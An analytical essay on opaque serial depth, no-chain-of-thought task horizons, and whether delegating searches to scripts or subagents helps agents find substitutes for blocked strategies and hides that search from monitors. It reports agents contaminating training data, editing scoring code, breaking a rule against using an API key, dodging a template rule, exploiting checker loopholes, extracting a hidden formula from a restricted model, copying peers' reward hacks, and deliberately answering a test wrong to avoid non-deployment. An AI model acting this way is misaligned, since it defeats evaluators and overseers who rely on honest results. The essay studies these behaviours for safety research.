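Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer can take only a limited number of steps, each depending on the one before, without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) set out to count those steps in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Counting layers gives only a rough estimate, because people disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers perform more sequential steps than others. So the Google DeepMind team borrowed a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

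We can treat a computation as a circuit, a network of gates joined by wires. Each gate takes one or two numbers, performs a simple operation, such as adding them or picking the larger, and passes on the result. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can work at the same time, so a shallow circuit can still do a lot of computation.

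Their small example is a neural network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. All four units work side by side, so this takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four numbers it receives by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). The addition takes only 2 steps because the unit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. This layer takes 4 steps.
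3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take 10 steps and a million take 20.

Many different circuits can compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network *f* as that of the shallowest one:

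Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*).

The circuit's size can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights in the network. Without that limit, a table listing the right output for every possible input would make any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the team writes down a reasonable circuit and counts its steps, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

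*Opaque* depth is the length of the longest path between points in the circuit that are marked as readable. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the count starts again at each token. A chain of thought can therefore run to thousands of tokens without adding much to the model's opaque depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds on opaque depth range from 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The smaller model's bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so even its maximum of 32,768 tokens accounts for only 120 of the steps.

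A limit on depth matters because, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer could solve in reasonable time. One of these is a standard form of planning, in which a system chooses a sequence of actions whose outcomes are partly random. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning between one token and the next. But these results concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out how much planning fits into 4,490 steps.

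The bound disappears if a model has a memory that stores unreadable internal states. The model can repeatedly retrieve a stored state, compute with it and save the result, so any item in the memory might be the product of an arbitrarily long unreadable computation, however few layers the model has. Counting every write to the memory would give an upper limit on the total, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that limit to be too high to reassure anyone. A group of agents that kept their shared notes in this form would have the same problem.

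### Which steps count as readable

A model's score depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of tokens and then revises it over many passes. Between passes, it carries forward the draft and lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper bound of 608,016 steps if everything passed between revisions counts as unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If it counts as readable, the bound falls to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. They argue for the lower bound because they could reduce the numbers to information about the few most likely tokens at each position without making the model do worse on their tests.

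Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to whoever applies the measure. They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points, or considering what training shaped those points to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the latter suggestion into a rule. For a point in the circuit to count as readable, it must meet three conditions:

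- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code, images and audio as well as ordinary text.
- Its output there still consists only of items it learned in that way, apart from a few markers with a known meaning. A design that adds invented tokens, or passes on lists of numbers, fails this condition.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data, for instance as a code for its own internal states.

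They add that developers must not train the model by backpropagating through that point. Under this rule, the states that DiffusionGemma passes between revisions count as unreadable, even though Engels and colleagues could decode much of them. Sheffield and colleagues consider such decoding worthwhile but expect it to work less well as models grow.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, they give an approximate formula:

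depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest of the Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, and a more careful count by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954. That is less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same model. The difference comes from the gates. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do the work of several. They also replace the earlier limit on circuit size with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates. A score means little unless one knows which version produced it.

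A company can apply the rule before training a model, using only the design and the training plan. It could then decide not to build a model whose reasoning would be too hard to follow. But the score doesn't change if later training makes the text unreadable. A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable.

Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately to separate today's models from designs that could reason at length without text. They thought it would be much harder to draw a line between degrees of legibility. They also worried that a rule requiring clean English would tempt companies to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

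### What the score leaves out

Sheffield and colleagues apply their depth measure to an "AI system", roughly a machine learning system deployed to solve a problem. This includes an agent that summarises its own history and a swarm of agents that communicate with each other. A swarm that communicates in text is no deeper than one model producing one token. If the agents exchange unreadable states instead, the longest chain of those states determines the swarm's depth.

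Neither the computer a model uses through tool calls nor the process of training a model is part of the AI system, and both exclusions matter for delegation. Sheffield and colleagues also don't count it as added depth when an AI model writes code to train another model or to adjust its own weights, provided that something readable, such as the code, comes between the model's internal states and the change to the weights.

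Sheffield and colleagues have good reasons to leave training and the computer out of a measure of models. Training sends corrections backwards through a network many times. If those corrections counted, every model would get an enormous score, and nobody could use the scores to tell a worrying design from an ordinary one. They also see training as something a company does to a model from outside, rather than as part of the model's own reasoning. They do count weight updates that a system makes repeatedly while it works on a single answer, because it could use these to pass unreadable information to itself. Leaving out the computer makes sense because giving a model a calculator does not make it better at thinking silently, and because an overseer can read the agent's code before anyone runs it.

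But the agent would get the same score whether its script tested ten million ranking rules or printed the date. If it trained a ranking model instead, the training would not count toward the score. The finished model probably wouldn't either, because Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies track depth only for general-purpose models. A company could truthfully report a low score for an agent that delegated all its searching to programs, and an overseer would learn nothing from the score about the computation those programs did.

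A subagent that reasons in text adds no depth because its tokens are words, which count as readable even if the parent's overseer never receives them or somebody deletes the log.

### The depth of a delegated search

Neither team applies the measure to a delegated search, so the extension below is not from their papers. It counts steps the way they do, and treats the request and the returned result as readable and everything between them as unreadable.

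Suppose that testing one ranking rule takes a circuit of depth *D*. The script has ten million rules to test, and no test needs the result of another, so in a circuit they can all happen side by side at depth *D*. Choosing the best then works like a knockout tournament, in which each round halves the field. Since 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, ten million candidates need 24 rounds. The depth of the whole search is therefore

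*D* + ⌈log₂ 10,000,000⌉ = *D* + 24,

plus a few steps to keep track of which rule each score belongs to. The script might test the rules one at a time and take all night over it. That makes no difference, because depth belongs to the function the script computes, and a shallow circuit could compute the same function. The ceiling on circuit size is no obstacle either. Spread over ten million tests, 10²⁶ gates would still allow 10¹⁹ for each.

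Now suppose the search runs in *k* rounds, and each round tests variations on the winner of the previous one. No round can start until the one before it has finished, so if each round has depth *R*, the search can have a depth of up to *k* × *R*. It might be less, because a shallower circuit might compute the same answer.

The two kinds of search can do equal amounts of work but have very different depths. If *D* is 100, a script that tests ten million rules independently has a depth of 124. A script that runs the same number of tests in 1,000 rounds of 10,000 could have a depth of up to 114,000, because each round would take 100 steps for the tests and 14 to pick a winner.

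Training is a dependent search, because each correction starts from the weights the last one produced. If each correction took 5,000 steps, a run of 100,000 corrections could reach a depth of 500 million steps. Saving the intermediate weights would not reduce this depth, because nobody can read them.

A subagent's opaque depth depends on which records the overseer can read. A subagent built on the smallest Gemma model might write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it reports. If the overseer has the log, the opaque depth is 1,954 by Sheffield and colleagues' count. An overseer who has only the brief and the report can't read any of those tokens, so the depth could be as much as 20,000 × 1,954, or about 39 million.

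Logs could also make the step-by-step script look shallower. If the script saved the winning rule after each round, and the company counted a list of a few dozen weights as readable, the longest unreadable path would drop from 114,000 steps to 114. Counting such a list as readable seems too generous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point gives only a snapshot of a computation and may not explain it. Unlike a list of winning weights, a chain of thought often does explain the model's reasoning, because models learn from and build on the way people reason in writing.

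This extended version of opaque serial depth counts training and step-by-step search but almost entirely misses brute force. It can also give too high a score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, scores unusually high largely because of two small routines that run in each of its 61 layers. Together they add 12,200 steps, yet each handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better version might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

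They also argue that the length of the path should matter more than the amount of work, because a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may eventually have to develop a particular one and revise it step by step. This is persuasive for the dangers they have in mind, such as a model that plots to take power or to run copies of itself without permission, but less so for a ranking rule, which is ready to use as soon as the script has scored it. A script can find a substitute by brute force if a single test is enough to recognise one that works and such substitutes are common enough among the candidates.

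Sheffield and colleagues propose a second quantity that would be more useful here, the total amount of arithmetic that AI models do together without readable text between them. They intend it for swarms of agents that exchange unreadable states, and it does not cover ordinary programs. If one extended it to programs, ten million tests would count for ten million times as much as one test. The same would be true of steps in a weather forecast, so an overseer could learn from a high total only that there was a lot of computation to ask about.

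### How long a task a model can do without writing

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but not how much it achieves with them. Researchers measure how much it achieves as AISI does, by making models answer immediately and rating each task by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon without chain of thought is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, reported in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems. He found that the figure had been doubling about every nine months.

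GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, was far ahead of that trend. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI measured the model's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Greenblatt's rate, this more than eightfold increase would have taken over two years.

AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If some of the problems, or close variants, were in Astra's training data, the model could have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out silently. AISI also had limited time for its tests and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

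*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested the model on 37 benchmarks in mathematics, puzzles, programming and other skills. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to find the task length at which its success rate falls to half. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers put this horizon at 2.5 hours, but the uncertainty ran from 13 minutes to beyond anything the tests could measure. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

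One reader objected that the narrow range came from the imaginary failures. Based on the real results, this reader thought Astra might well succeed on half of all tasks that take people two to four hours, and that one could conclude only that its horizon was probably above 8 minutes. The objection seems right about the upper end, since the estimate rose to between 1.1 and 1.6 hours when the researchers checked it with one imaginary benchmark instead of ten.

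Astra's horizon also varied widely between benchmarks, which a single overall number doesn't show. On the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable figure, it ranged from 15 seconds for a number puzzle called KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring another agent's actions. These horizons require success only half the time. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the horizon for 80% success was only about a minute and a half.

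Greater depth alone doesn't seem to explain the jump in the time horizon, and models have evidently been learning to do more with the steps they have. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Even a threefold increase would be much smaller than the rise in the time horizon. Depth has also grown slowly in open models, and Sheffield and colleagues expect it to double only every three to four years if past trends continue.

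Models can also use extra computation that adds almost no depth. In the tests of Astra on the 37 benchmarks, adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics question raised its score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no reasoning, but they gave the model more tokens to compute on in parallel.

All these tests measure what a model can do alone. An agent that delegates has to do much less alone, because it needs only enough reasoning to frame the request and judge the result. In the video site example, the agent has to choose a few dozen signals and a way to estimate watch time, which might take an experienced analyst half an hour. The script would then test ten million rules, which would take a person 19 years at a minute per rule without a break.

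## Whether delegation makes the search for substitutes more effective

A script that tests ten million ranking rules might not return a substitute for promoting outrage. The rules may not include one, or harmless rules may score higher. The Arbital article on nearest unblocked strategies lists three preconditions for the problem, and delegation affects each differently.

### The three preconditions

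1. The AI searches for whatever meets some criterion. If people block one strategy, the search may reach a similar one that meets the criterion for the same reason.
2. The domain is so rich that people can't be sure they have described every strategy close to the blocked one.
3. People have no exact definition of what they value in that domain.

The problem goes away when the second or third precondition fails, as two games show. In noughts and crosses, anyone can check all nine squares, so a ban on the centre leaves no other square that works almost like it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program can have an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching what counts as good play.

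Delegating to a program satisfies the first precondition even if the agent did not. An agent reasoning in words may settle for the first ranking rule that seems good enough, or drop an idea because it goes against the spirit of the ban. A script selects only by the score, and training optimizes only the loss. A subagent can use the same kind of judgement as its parent, but its criterion may differ. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, such an agent must either reason without starting intelligent subsystems or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals.

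Delegation can make the domain larger or smaller. A script that combines thirty signals searches a smaller domain than an agent that could also suggest new notifications or a different page layout. But even the script's domain has 9 × 10²⁰ combinations, so nobody could list all the neighbours of a banned rule. A ranking model with millions of weights has an even larger domain.

The company has no exact definition of outrage, whoever does the searching, but a script needs one. Somebody has to replace "do not promote outrage" with a test that gives a definite answer for every rule, and any substitutes will be rules that pass the test but still promote outrage.

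### A goal with exceptions

In his comment on the Arbital article, Christiano explained why he doubted that anyone would build such a system. He called a design that maximises a goal minus ad hoc penalties "totally doomed", and expected reasonable people to work on other designs. He therefore read the article as an argument against giving an AI an explicit goal. One alternative he favoured was an approval agent, which chooses actions it expects its overseer to approve of.

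Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will "be consequentialists or take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and was willing to bet that even approval agents would do so once someone worked out their design in more detail.

Today's agents partly support Christiano's view. A language model asked for a ranking rule can interpret "do not promote outrage" roughly as the company meant it, and it does not work from a formula with penalties attached. But the searches that agents delegate often have the form he thought would fail. The video site's script maximises predicted watch time and discards whatever fails the filter. Yudkowsky's reply applies here, because part of the system is maximising over a rich space even if the agent is not.

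People also give agents goals with lists of exceptions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can train other language models. Its instructions ask for "maximum performance" on a benchmark, then list seven rules. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), four of these rules look like patches added after early experiments. Rank and colleagues do report that they changed their instructions after agents cheated.

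In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to avoid endlessly adding rules. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they keep adding rules for other colors. Armstrong proposed that the robot should instead learn what the rules have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases.

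He hoped that this could go much further, so that an AI given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether it would instead learn to manipulate the people writing the rules. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

One reader objected that nobody with a human level of understanding would need so many patches. If a grandfather shouts at a child for breaking a white vase, the child does not conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Current language models are much closer to the child than to the robot. However, an agent that understands the ban on outrage can give a script only a test, such as the filter on labels, and not its understanding, so the script is in the same position as the robot.

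Another reader gave a real case from before language models. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the organisers ruled out a strategy by changing the rules, and Eurisko found one close to it.

### Scale and insight

A simple model shows how much the number of candidates matters. Suppose that a share *p* of the rules that pass the filter are substitutes, and that a search draws *N* of these rules at random. The chance that it meets at least one substitute is

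1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Share of substitutes, *p* | Candidates, *N* | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 500, considered in words | 0.05% |
| One in a million | Ten million, tested by a script | Over 99.99% |
| One in a thousand | 500, considered in words | 39% |

In the last row, the agent's reasoning leads it towards promising rules, so it comes across substitutes a thousand times as often as it would by chance. To match the script with only 500 candidates, the agent would have to raise the share of substitutes among them to 2%, which is 20,000 times the original share. Testing more candidates therefore matters most when the agent has little insight. An agent that doesn't know what makes viewers angry would almost never think of a substitute, but a script would almost certainly test one without that knowledge.

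But testing more rules makes the script more likely to return a substitute only if substitutes tend to score near the top. The script would test about ten substitutes among its ten million rules, and it returns only the rule with the highest score. If substitutes scored no better than other rules, the chance that this rule was a substitute would be one in a million, however many rules the script tested.

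There is some reason to expect substitutes to score well. Armstrong points out that an AI tries a behaviour because it scores well, so if people ban it, other high-scoring behaviours are probably close by. If every substitute beat every harmless rule, the script would return a substitute more than 99.99% of the time.

An agent can also combine its insight with a script's large-scale search. If the agent chose signals that made one in a thousand rules a substitute, the script would try about 10,000 substitutes. An agent that understood the purpose of the ban could instead use that insight to make substitutes rarer, for instance by leaving the speed of replies from strangers out of the signals.

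AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, deliberately combines delegation with search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones go back to the model for further changes. In the mode used most, each program is itself a search method with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems and matched it on 36.

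Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong language model with one that cost a fifteenth to a thirtieth as much per token. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but could beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, it never found the most elaborate constructions. This suggests that extra tries can make up for weaker ideas only to a point, though the experiments involved mathematics rather than evading blocks.

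A good search method can also find better solutions than a faster search. In a problem about placing points on a three-dimensional grid, AlphaEvolve found larger sets of points than an earlier project had, even though it ran on ordinary processors and the earlier project had used faster graphics chips. It apparently succeeded because it tried thousands of unusual search methods until one worked. An agent that writes several kinds of search script could benefit in the same way.

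### When the block gets lost

The model assumes that the block stays the same when the parent agent delegates. In practice, the parent might leave it out, turn it into a formal test, or pass it on in words and explain its purpose.

If the parent doesn't mention the ban, the delegate doesn't need a substitute and can return the forbidden strategy itself, such as a ranking rule that counts angry reactions. The company's filter would catch that particular rule, but it was only meant to back up an agent that knew about the ban.

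Even a single agent can lose track of a rule during a long job. Rank and colleagues gave their agents a key to OpenAI's models and allowed them to use it only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. After hours of failed training, around the seventh hour, it generated the data anyway, without mentioning the rule again. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. The agent did exactly what the rule prohibited, so it had not found a substitute.

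### The block as a formal test

A delegate given a formal test will optimise for the test, even if the request also describes the intention in words. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way of tiling an *n* × *n* grid that worked for every *n*, but they scored its programs only where *n* was a perfect square. Although the language model could read the request, AlphaEvolve selected programs by their scores. It found the best possible tiling for every perfect square, while its results on other sizes were uneven.

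Many of AlphaEvolve's exploits were loopholes, meaning gaps that nobody had yet tried to close. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, gives an example in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners, and their checker counted distances as equal if they matched to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences between the distances were too small for the checker to detect.

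Closing a loophole shows whether the search will find a substitute. For the polygons, it seems not to have found one. The scoring formula that Georgiev and colleagues published penalises very short sides, which stopped AlphaEvolve from moving corners close together. The system then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

A guessing game is a clearer case of a search getting around an existing block. AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden formula, and could pay to question a cheap language model that had the formula. Georgiev and colleagues had instructed that model to answer only simple questions and never to reveal the whole formula. The search found that certain phrasings sometimes led the model to mention the formula in its reply. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract it.

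This counts as a substitute because, after the block was in place, the search reached the same end by a route the block did not cover. However, the instruction applied to the cheap model, not to AlphaEvolve. The researchers then restricted the answers to "yes" and "no", which seemed to work better, although the cheap model often got those answers wrong.

Searches for faster computer code have found loopholes too. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside reader then noticed that some of the kernels had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×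 Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana acknowledged this.

Sakana's researchers later measured how much such flaws could inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search on 200 tasks from an existing benchmark and found an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that exploited the flaws had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than the original code, for example because they left out operations that did not affect the particular test.

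In each round of this small search, the language models proposed eight kernels, and the system ran four of them on a chip. In the probability model, *p* was high enough that finding an exploit did not take millions of tries. But Lange and colleagues do not show that the search moved from one exploit to another because somebody had blocked the first, so these exploits are loopholes as well.

### The block passed on in words

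PostTrainBench shows what agents do with rules they can read and largely understand. Each agent received one of four small base models (models that have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions), one of seven benchmarks to improve it on, a graphics chip and ten hours. The rules let agents choose their methods and data but barred them from training on the benchmark's test questions, altering the scoring script or submitting a different model.

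The agents often respected the purpose of these rules. In one run, Claude noticed that a ready-made version of the model, trained to follow instructions, would do well. It then reread what the user had said and decided it had to use the base model.

In early versions of the experiment, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a ready-made model. Rank and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and added an AI judge to review each run's code. When they tested more agents, the judge flagged five of them for a total of 23 cases of contamination, meaning that the training data included test material. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score of any agent and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The judge may have missed some cases or flagged others wrongly.

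Most of the cases the researchers describe are plain violations of the rules. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions in a science benchmark and repeated them ten times to help its model memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied some programming problems and disguised them by renaming the functions. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after failing to train its own.

Other cases come closer to a nearest unblocked strategy. The judge's instructions allowed agents to look at test questions but not to train on them. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which questions its model got wrong and wrote new training data to correct those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria of a medical benchmark and tailored its data to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination, but neither agent had to copy a question or an answer. These methods are arguably substitutes for copying, though there is no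 evidence that the agents chose them because they could not copy the questions.

The best example involves a template, the markers that show a model where each turn of a conversation begins. The scoring script used a fixed template for each base model, and the rules forbade agents to change the script or its templates. Gemini 3 Pro trained its model with a different template and noticed the mismatch only afterwards. It then changed the model's configuration so that the script would wrongly classify it as another type of model and apply the template Gemini wanted. This had the same effect as editing the forbidden files but left them untouched. Gemini disclosed the change in its final message.

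Substitutes can also be harmless. Agents were not allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI key, but they were free to write it themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 did so for the medical benchmark, making up patients' questions and suitable answers.

PostTrainBench gives good evidence that agents can find substitutes, but weaker evidence that delegation helps them do so. Gemini came up with the configuration change on its own, not through a large search. None of these experiments compares the same agents, under the same block, with and without a delegate.

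Subagents working at the same time may also learn from one another's violations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session as one agent. Most agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

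Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see in a shared record that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 (34%) also cheated.

It is hard to say how much of that 34% was due to the example. In a separate test, agents saw no cheat but read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%). Other comparisons isolate the effect of the label better. In one, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

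Vaid offers two explanations. The label "accepted" may act as permission, and the record supplies working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Rejecting a cheat withdraws the permission but leaves the method visible in the record. Subagents that share a record could therefore find it easier to break a rule after a reviewer catches one of them trying, whereas in a simple script a rejected candidate has no influence on the next one.

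The effect was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, where the record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two.

A narrow handoff sometimes reduced the spread of cheating. Some agents saw an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem, then got a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose record was empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A parent that passes on little of its context may omit the reason for a rule, but it may also keep the new agent from seeing a bad example.

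These agents were not finding substitutes either, since their instructions forbade tailoring code to the test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. The results show how a known violation can spread among delegates, but they don't show how delegates might discover a new strategy that the rules do not cover.

### Delegation as the substitute

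An agent might also delegate because the block does not cover what its delegate does. In the happiness example, the AI had an incentive to use a machine when the penalty covered only its own actions, and to pay people when the penalty also covered machines. Armstrong works out a similar case in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

An agent moves one square at a time around a grid, and earns a reward when it or another robot reaches a blue button. Its designers do not want it to gain too much power over its surroundings. They measure its power by how quickly it could reach a red button, and penalise any increase compared with its starting position. If the agent starts eight squares from the red button and is now *d* squares away, the penalty is proportional to

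max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive. If γ were 0.9, this quantity would be 0.47 on a square next to the red button, and zero at a distance of eight squares or more.

The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the penalty encourages the agent to take a long detour. But the agent can build a second robot and send it along the short route. The formula measures only how easily the agent itself could get the red button pressed, which has not changed, so the agent gets its reward with no penalty.

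This works only if the agent gives up some control over the robot. If the robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could have the red button pressed in a single turn, and the penalty would apply. The robot must still avoid pressing the red button. Armstrong describes this as replacing a restriction on having a power with a weaker restriction on using it.

The designers could try to include the robot's power in the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the second robot might have no brain and roll straight ahead, like a boulder. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. A script that tests ranking rules raises the same difficulty, since it can have large effects without making any choices.

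The result depends on how the designers write the penalty. A penalty for losing power would prevent the agent from giving its only legs to an independent robot. Armstrong also notes that an agent could escape the original penalty without a subagent, by limiting its own future moves. His argument concerns one family of penalties, mostly in a toy world. No agent in the experiments described above delegated to get around a block.

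Still, an ordinary rule can have the same weakness by accident. The video site's filter looks for forbidden signals in the formula of a ranking rule, so it has nothing to inspect if the agent trains a ranking model instead. The agent might have chosen training only because it expected better results, but the filter could no longer check whether the ranking obeys the ban.

### Searching only where somebody allows it

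Delegating to a program can also make substitutes less likely, because the program searches only the space it is given. If that space contains no substitutes, *p* is zero, and even ten million tests will not find one. An agent reasoning in words has no such boundary, and might suggest a notification that tells people when a stranger has insulted them.

It is hard to know that *p* is zero. Even if the company removed reaction counts and reply speeds from the script's signals, a video's length and the hour people watch it might together pick out angry political clips. Using fewer signals would make such combinations rarer and easier to check, but would probably also rule out some harmless ways to increase watch time.

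Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve often have a program produce only part of the answer. In a small example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a program outputs positions for the centres of some circles, and a separate checker calculates the radius. The program never supplies a radius, so it can't raise its score by reporting a larger one. The checker also scores every program by the same standard.

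Another advantage of a fixed evaluator is that people can correct it and run the search again. The "moving sofa" problem asks for the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve could have proposed movements that passed through the walls between one recorded position and the next. Tao explains that the team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout.

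With this stricter scoring, the system came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark for kernels, with more varied inputs and starting conditions. Their search still found improvements, but the speedups reached only about 2.5 times.

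An agent that reasons in words is harder to correct in this way, since nobody can be sure how it will interpret a revised instruction. But correcting an evaluator is another round of patching, and somebody must first notice the fault. Tao reports that designing evaluators AlphaEvolve could not exploit took considerable human effort, even for problems where the mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted. The video site could rerun its script with a better filter, but it has no equivalent of a proof that a sofa fits through a corridor, so people would have to look at what the new rule promoted and decide whether it was acceptable.

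## Whether delegation makes the search harder to see

If the video site's agent had worked out its new ranking rule in writing, a monitor might have stopped the rule before anyone had to look at what it promoted. The claim that delegation takes this chance away rests on three premises:

- Monitors catch substitutes by reading an agent's reasoning while it considers them.
- Delegation moves that consideration out of the text that monitors read.
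- The request and the result don't give the substitute away.

The argument that delegation makes the search harder to see depends on three assumptions. The first is that monitors catch substitutes reasonably often by reading the agent's reasoning, since otherwise delegation would remove little oversight. The second is that the monitor doesn't also read the delegate's log, where it could still see the search. The third is that the new rule doesn't plainly promote outrage, because if it did, nobody would need to know how the agent had found it.

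### What monitors catch by reading

Much of the evidence that reading helps comes from OpenAI. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out the tests behind the company's finding that monitors do far worse without the chain of thought. OpenAI counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a model does a task, and then a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers have to know the right answer to that question, and they found three ways to make sure of it:

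- They change something about the task and check whether the model's answers shift. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model. In one case, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to know a lot about cybersecurity. One chain of thought then included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
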